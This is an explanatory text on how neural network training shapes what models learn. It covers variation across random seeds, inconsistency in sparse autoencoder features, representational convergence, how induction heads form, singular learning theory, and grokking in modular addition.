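In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities arise from chance differences between training runs. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. A few runs began to succeed once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded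 only at considerably larger sizes. The task did require a minimum size, but training one model at each size would usually have overestimated it.

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in the loss as well as in the exact-match scores. Exact-match scoring could create two clusters by itself, since a single wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong, but the loss changes smoothly.

They couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch 80 times, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing Qwen2.5 models and continued training them on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the runs of the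 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The larger model's runs split in the same way when it had fewer exam questions to learn from, so the larger size reduced the number of exam questions at which the split occurred but didn't prevent it.

Greater size can also make runs differ more. Zhao and colleagues used Qin and colleagues' task of turning statements into questions. With one mix of training sentences, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), the larger of two BERT models also varied more over 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each. After allowing for luck with the particular test questions, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for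 the smaller.

So larger models tend to agree more about ordinary text, but they don't always agree more about cases that the training data leave open. Evidence about much larger models is scarce because repeated training runs are expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but its checkpoints are not public.

People can therefore predict only a distribution of networks from a recipe. We can speak of "the network" a recipe produces when nearly all runs fall into one cluster and the spread within it is small compared with the difference that matters. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs meets this standard when we compare it with BiT, which is 10 points more accurate. The BERT networks' failure on passives also meets it, but their handling of "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't, and neither do a small language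 model's answers to individual questions.

A few runs may not be enough to reveal a second cluster. If 20% of runs belong to it, a sample of five will miss it about a third of the time, and a sample of ten about a tenth of the time. Researchers who find two clusters should report both, because an average would hide them. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds means treating the differences between runs as noise.

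### Dictionaries have seeds too

The sparse dictionaries that researchers use to find features also depend on a random seed, which further complicates comparing the features inside two networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several dictionaries on the same language model, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions were similar enough.

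For a model with 160 million parameters, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so each dictionary missed some interpretable features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of dictionary was more consistent.

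Every comparison used the same language model, so these differences don't show how much language models vary. But they do mean that finding a feature in one network and not in another is weak evidence that the networks differ.

The differences between dictionaries may also be less serious than they look, because two dictionaries can contain different features that span the same space. Similarly, two people can describe the same position on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that many unstable features are like these axes. In a test on artificial data, 80 features could each be identified separately, while another 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds nearly always found the 80, but found each of the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

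More data can also help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one, but only 2% of its features were close matches. With 50 million tokens, 29% were. Two dictionaries can therefore both reconstruct activations well and still contain different features.

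### Different recipes, similar representations

Different recipes can also lead to similar networks, as Chen and Bonner found for vision. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either recover the same world behind them.

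Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks are by comparing which inputs each one places close together. They listed each picture's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculated the fraction that the lists shared. If each list has ten neighbours and three are on both, the score is 0.3. They compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, and found that models that could do more tasks were more alike.

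They also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

Huh and colleagues offer two explanations for convergence that would apply to many recipes. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so networks with broader training have less room to differ. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so if a best solution exists, two large networks are more likely to be able to reach it than two small ones. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence is limited when inputs carry different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

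Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Many similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions, so wider networks can look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This means comparing 144 pairs for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, so deeper networks have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

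Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions. They repeated the whole comparison on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above the level this produced. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Chance has little effect on the neighbour score, because with 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their neighbours.

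This supports a weaker claim than the original. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging towards.

Philosophical critics object to inferring from the similarity of networks' representations that they capture reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events in the world isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it. Huh and colleagues offer a more precise version of the explanation, in which the similarity of two events reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This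 is essentially the statistic from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between networks can't settle what either network represents. This is a strong objection to the claim about reality, because networks could also agree if their training data had the same biases, but it doesn't count against the finding that they agree.

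That finding is compatible with the differences between seeds, because two networks can treat the same pictures as similar and still respond differently to a pixelated one. The nearest-neighbour measure also doesn't show which computation a network performs, and even small networks trained to do clock arithmetic can learn different algorithms.

If different recipes do lead to the same result, no single ingredient explains it. The one-weight network from the first section is a simple case. When its only data is the pair (2, 6), the best weight is 3 for both squared and absolute error, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches 3, or gets very close, from any starting weight. So even if the network was trained with squared error, that choice doesn't explain why it multiplies by 3. It does so because it was trained to fit that pair.

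If different recipes led to similar networks, people could predict some things about a network without knowing its exact recipe. To explain the similarity, researchers would have to vary what the recipes have in common, such as similar data or the need to do many tasks, and find out which of these matter.

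## Watching a network through training

Most of the experiments so far compared networks at the end of training. Researchers can also save checkpoints during training and run the same tests on each, which shows the order in which a network's abilities and internal parts appeared. Naomi Saphra thinks researchers who skip this step can easily misread what they find. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she uses the title phrase for methods that study only a model's final state and ignore how it developed.

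### Cuckoos, tailbones and cat neurons

Saphra's example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The nesting bird fed the young cuckoo even more eagerly than its own chicks, so for centuries Europeans believed that it felt honoured and welcomed the chance to show Christian hospitality. After Darwin, people could see the bird as having been tricked. Both explanations fit the feeding, so choosing between them required an account of how cuckoos evolved.

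A striking unit in a trained network may be important to how the network works, but it may also be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes units in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these units from developing, even though the units look essential. According to Biderman and colleagues, whose team includes Saphra, later work explained this by showing that the units were a remnant of early training.

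Switching off part of a trained network is a better test of what that part does than inspecting it, but the result can still mislead, as Saphra explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Removing a useless leftover may do damage because other parts have adapted to it. Removing a different part may have no effect even though the network needed it earlier in training to reach its final state, much as a species might evolve webbing for gliding before it evolves wings.

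Saphra proposes that researchers repeat each analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She had to do this for networks that fell into separate basins, some relying on a shortcut and others on syntax, because those in the worse basin might simply have been slower to reach the better one. Over time, networks near the centre of either basin became more firmly attached to it, although some others crossed over. She accepts that simple claims, such as that a unit responds to a certain word, can be supported without studying training history, and that causal claims need experiments as well as observation.

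### How induction heads form

The best-known discovery from checkpoints concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. The model completes the name in two steps:

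1. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it. The first piece of "Dursley" therefore carries a record of "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer looks for a token with that record, finds the first piece of "Dursley", and makes the model more likely to produce it next.

The second head is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it isn't a memorised table of common phrases.

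Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens. In the same window the models became much better at using context, as measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Before the window, the geometric mean of the probability they gave the correct token was less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 1.5 times as high, and it stayed there. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Some predictions got worse, as we would expect from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" has twice preceded "Dursley", the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" went up.

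In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) predict how long an induction head takes to emerge. They simplified the task and the architecture until they could prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, just three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head. The time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple that time.

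A network can lose in-context learning as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on artificial data that the networks could predict from either the context or memory. The networks first learned to use the context, then came to rely on memory instead, while the training loss continued to fall. Someone with only the last checkpoint might conclude that this training setup never produces in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models also rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it.

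### From single words to longer phrases

Language models' predictions also change in a regular order across checkpoints. An n-gram model is an old, simple language model that counts short sequences of words. If "of" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "the" follows it 300 times, a two-word model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 after "of". A one-word model uses only each word's overall frequency.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five transformers with 124 million parameters and compared their predictions with n-gram models of different lengths. The transformers most resembled the one-word model after about 1,000 steps, then the two-word, three-word, four-word and five-word models in turn. Their attempts to continue "This is" give an idea of the change:

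| Training step | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 100 | a long row of commas |
| 1,000 | "a few of the first of the same of the world's" and so on |
| 10,000 | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |
| 1,000,000 | an advertisement for a home in North Vancouver |

The order of the n-gram stages doesn't seem to depend on the transformer architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering transformers, two other architectures (Mamba and RWKV) and two sets of training text. All the models passed through the stages in the same order. When the researchers trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. An explanation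 of these stages should therefore start from the objective of predicting the next word and the statistics of English, which all the training recipes share.

Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. This doesn't show that language models only count words, because larger models moved further away from short n-grams as training went on, and the small unexplained remainder could include much of what people want a language model for.

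Changes inside the models follow a sequence too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, the effective number is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of directions of variation is 2 when two directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 when the shares are 90% and 10%. In two families of language models, this number fell quickly at the start of training, then grew two- or threefold, then shrank again as variation gathered along the dominant directions. The models matched n-gram statistics most closely towards the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the contraction.

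Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small solvable model, provided that some answers were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were possible answers. Both conditions hold for language models. There may be more than three phases, because one of the larger models showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

### Jumps beneath a smooth loss curve

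Induction heads are unusual because their formation visibly changes the overall loss. Most sudden improvements don't, because the loss averages over many predictions, and many small steps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Linear networks learn their modes in steps of this kind. Chang and colleagues found sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual tokens, often at similar times in all five runs.

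Predicting a single token can also depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss by direction in weight space as well as by token. As in the credit assignment problem, a small step changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all directions, of the slope along each direction times the distance moved along it. They kept these terms separate and grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

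They tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but didn't isolate carrying, since only 51% of tokens in the purest group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, the purest group reached 97%. The comparison slightly favors the method, because clustering along many directions gives more chances to find a pure group by luck. But the first two directions alone yielded a group that was 90% carries.

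In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers chose the final labels by hand, and both models were small. The method can still reveal skills that nobody had thought to test for, whereas the search for induction heads began with a known mechanism.

### Why timing is not enough

In dozens of models, induction heads appeared at the same time as the model got better at using context, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Olsson and colleagues point out that both changes might result from something else, such as the model learning to pass information from one layer's heads to the next. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for their largest models, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

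"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore tested a changed architecture. An attention head finds tokens by their keys, and in the new version each token's key also contained some of the previous token's key, which made the first of an induction head's two steps unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, now showed the improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. Switching off induction heads in small attention-only models also removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

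Trott describes a similar check on how models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a small model, two heads began to attend to the informative adjective just as the model began to distinguish the meanings. Trott and a colleague then switched off such heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training, when the models couldn't yet distinguish the meanings, but it reduced performance later. The models still kept some of the ability, particularly larger models, where other heads could do the same job.

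A part of a network can also be useful early in training and stop mattering later. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label items using examples in the input. Early on, the first-layer heads reduced the loss through their direct connection to the output. By the end of training, cutting this connection lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, because the induction heads in the second layer had taken over.

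### Suppressing a structure while it forms

The most thorough experiment of this kind used BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one of BERT's attention heads links "nests" to "ugly" and another links it to "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this tendency of heads to specialise in grammatical relations "syntactic attention structure". Earlier researchers had found it in fully trained models, and had shown that removing these heads did more damage than removing others.

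Chen and colleagues saw the structure appear abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, along with a steep fall in the loss. Immediately afterwards, BERT improved on a grammar test of whether it prefers "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". Yet when they compared 25 finished models with different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

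To find out whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss, the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head pays from one to the other. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The experiment is a counterfactual retraining in which the changed ingredient is the objective. The results, averaged over three seeds, were:

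| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammar and left the model worse overall, so the structure, or something closely tied to it, contributes to grammar. But these models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had found some other way to get many of the sentences right. Rewarding the structure hardly improved grammar and badly damaged word prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs only a certain amount of the structure. If all 25 finished models had enough, that would also explain why they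 showed no correlation between structure and grammar.

The penalty's timing also mattered. While the penalty suppressed the structure, models switched at around 6,000 steps to a different strategy, which seems to use more distant words with little regard for grammar. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better at 100,000 steps but no longer at 300,000. Lifting it midway through the switch produced the worst models on every measure. When they lifted it later still, syntactic attention never rose suddenly.

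An analysis of finished models would have missed most of this. However, the experiment's penalty discourages all strong attention between related words, whatever its purpose, so the loss in grammatical ability might partly come from damage to other computations that use the same connections.

### Singular learning theory

Researchers have begun to use the term "developmental interpretability" for the study of how a model's internal mechanisms form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares this study to embryology, and ordinary mechanistic work to adult anatomy. Part of its appeal is safety, since people who could detect a dangerous ability as it formed might be able to stop it.

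One branch of the field uses singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Its main measurement is the local learning coefficient, which describes how much freedom the weights have around a solution. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

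$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (it has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in Chen and colleagues' penalty). Some small cases show what it counts:

| Loss near the minimum | Number of weights | Volume left when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(w-3)^2$ | 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
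| $(a-1)^2 + (b-2)^2$ | 2 | 1/100 | 1 |
| $(a+b-3)^2$ | 2 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | about 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each weight that the data determine in the ordinary way adds a half to the coefficient. In the third row, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, so together they add a half. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution, one in which fewer aspects of the weights have to be right.

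Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner, which keeps every possible set of weights in play and weighs them by how well they fit, trades accuracy against this kind of simplicity. With $n$ examples and an average loss of $L$, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 40. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,192 and 1,368, so the learner favors the simpler solution. With 100,000, they are about 11,115 and 10,461, so it favors the more accurate one. The learner can therefore switch suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the data increase.

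In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. Their estimates divided training into stages that matched when the model learned two-word statistics, then statistics of longer sequences, then the two parts of the induction mechanism, one after the other. George Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for individual attention heads and found that it changed differently over training in heads with different functions.

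These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what to look for. A change in the coefficient shows that the solution has become more or less complex, but people still have to work out what the model has learned. The theory also describes a Bayesian learner given more and more data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the weights. Researchers conjecture that the sudden changes in training are the ones in the theory, and small examples such as the toy models of superposition provide some support. The coefficient also describes a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. Researchers estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights, and the result can depend on how they set up this sampling. Plenty of learning may be gradual, so the theory's account of why networks generalise might prove more valuable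 than its account of sudden changes.

### Predict, intervene, design

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman and colleagues propose three signs that researchers are coming to understand training. First, they can predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it starts. Second, they can notice and correct a problem during a training run. Third, and hardest, they can choose the properties in advance and design training that reliably produces them. None of these proves understanding by itself, because someone could predict a property by extending a curve, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why it worked.

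On this test, Biderman and colleagues consider research on network internals promising but uneven. They praise the work on induction heads and syntactic attention, but say that most studies still describe a single model, often at a single checkpoint. The level of description matters too. In one study that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, the overall mechanism stayed the same while the particular units kept changing. A claim about a specific neuron may therefore not hold even for the same model slightly later in training.

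They are harsher about fairness research, which they call "largely uninterested in catching up". Researchers have documented many biases in finished models, but can't say what training data would produce a chosen result. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as official employment figures do. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to those figures isn't enough, and no known training method produces that result.

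Of the behaviours studied this way, memorisation is the best explained. Biderman and colleagues, who built the Pythia models, predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found that order had no effect, but later studies with better methods found that it did. Other work suggests that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, perhaps because by then they have learned enough language to store a passage and still have spare capacity. But nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise without training it first.

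Some researchers reply that engineering already works without such a theory, or that urgent safety problems can't wait for one. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick fixes and want to add to them. Access is a more practical obstacle. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that let outsiders examine a model's internals rarely share its training checkpoints, and that multiple runs of a large model are rarer still.

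## One small network explained both ways

A small network that learns modular addition is the best case for comparing the two kinds of explanation, because researchers have nearly complete accounts of both its computation and its training. In addition modulo 7, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2.

### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The researchers found that it adds in four steps:

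1. The embedding turns each input $a$ into $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. This places the numbers around a circle. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, and the network uses several at once.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine the two inputs using the identities
$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
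3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the network would represent 5 as (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 as (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (after rounding), which is the point for 2. The first row below shows the scores for all seven answers, and the other rows show the scores with more frequencies.

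| Frequencies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but using more frequencies increases its lead over the wrong answers. This matters more with 113 numbers, where an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

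There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five cosines, one for each, accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network to test their account:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
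| Remove the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. This is much stronger evidence than circuit tracing has provided for language models, where the parts researchers leave out usually matter.

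Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products appear in the hidden layer, but they didn't fully explain how ReLU units, which can't multiply their inputs directly, produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes this layer as doing numerical integration. In effect, each unit supplies one sample of a curve, and the output layer adds up the samples to approximate the area under it. In networks without attention, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found input weights closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to smooth waves.

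### Why training favours single frequencies

A network could fit all the data without using single-frequency waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained why training prefers them. A network's margin here is the smallest lead that the right answer has over the best wrong one on any example. With a tiny penalty on large weights, the weights that minimise the objective have nearly the largest margin possible for their size. Morwani and colleagues worked out what a network with the largest margin looks like, under these assumptions:

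- The network has one hidden layer, its units square their input, and it has no biases.
- It has at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units, which is 448 for $p = 113$.
- It trains on every pair of inputs.
- The penalty adds up the cubes of the units' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay corresponds to adding up squares.
- Training finds the best weights.

They started with a single unit. Its average contribution to a slightly simplified margin is proportional to

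$$\sum_{j \neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u(j)$, $\hat v(j)$ and $\hat w(j)$ are the strengths of frequency $j$ in the unit's weights from the first input, from the second input and to the output. The unit's size limits the sum of the squares of these strengths. If a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so each product falls by a factor of 2.83. The two products together come to only 71% of what one frequency would give. A unit therefore does best with a single frequency.

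The network as a whole does best when it uses every frequency. Doubling a unit's weights multiplies both its output and its penalty by eight, so the same total output can be divided among more units without increasing the penalty. Modulo 7, the right answer leads by 0.38 if all the output goes to one frequency, by 0.80 if two frequencies share it equally, and by 1.17 if three do. This is consistent with the theorem that every frequency appears somewhere in a network with the largest margin.

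Trained networks that met the assumptions about architecture and penalty came close to the predicted margin, and nearly every unit had a single frequency. Networks with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay came fairly close, with about 90% of a typical unit's power at one frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers. For four numbers modulo 47, its theorem requires 2,944 hidden units, and a trained network of that size used all 23 frequencies.

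The theorem describes the best weights but not how gradient descent reaches them. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), explaining precisely how these features emerge was still an open problem. Its theory predicts that a network learns the strongest frequencies in its input codes first, much as deep linear networks learn their strongest modes first. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues against presupposing frequencies, as some theories of training do by describing the weights in terms of them from the start. It instead works out which terms dominate the gradient, and so derives the selection of frequencies from the training data.

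### Why the right answers come late

The theorem also doesn't explain how a network learns to add pairs it has never seen, because it assumes training on every pair. Nanda and colleagues' network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the unseen pairs. It reached nearly 100% on the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers first reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022.

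*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A network with two weights computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1. Gradient descent changes both equally, so they soon reach about 0 and 2. The network now fits its data but outputs about 2 for 3 + 1.

Weight decay then shrinks the difference between the two weights, because the data keep their sum near 2 but don't constrain their difference. If weight decay shrinks every weight by 1% per step, the difference halves about every 69 steps, and the weights drift towards 1 and 1. Of all the weights that fit the data, these have the smallest sum of squares, and with them the network also happens to add any two numbers correctly. Without weight decay, the weights would have stayed at 0 and 2.

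Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with slight weight decay goes through the same two phases in a wide range of models. The weights first fit the data, then slowly get smaller while still fitting it. The second phase takes time inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. Their experiments used artificial regression problems, not modular addition.

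In modular addition, a network that memorises its training pairs needs more weight for each extra pair, while the circular method costs about the same for any number of pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the result as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the cheaper method depends on the amount of data, which fits what they found:

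| Share of pairs in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | no generalisation within 40,000 passes |
| 30% to 50% | generalisation long after memorisation |
| 60% or more | immediate generalisation |

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track the network's change from memorising to the circular method. They removed the five key frequencies from the network's scores at many points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the pairs without relying on these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them raised the loss more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The weights shrank sharply and the test loss fell only after that. So the circular method had formed before the test loss fell, and the sudden improvement came as weight decay removed the memorised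 answers. But the researchers needed the finished network to identify which frequencies to remove, and they say they couldn't have predicted when the improvement would come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* provides further evidence that the structure comes first. Its networks were trained on so many false labels that they scored only 0.40%, but idealised networks built from the wave positions in their weights scored 95.8%.

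Weight decay is a good explanation for grokking in Nanda and colleagues' runs, but probably not for all grokking. Their networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation, though dropout could replace weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in modular arithmetic with no weight decay and with weights that grew throughout training. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) lists a change from lazy to rich training among the rival explanations.

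### Which frequencies, and how many

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main run with four other seeds. All five networks used the same method but different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The objective, learning rule and architecture can't explain why the main run used frequency 14 instead of 15. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 turns one frequency into another and leaves the task unchanged, so all 56 frequencies are equivalent for the task. Only random choices, such as the starting weights or the selection of training pairs, can favour some frequencies over others.

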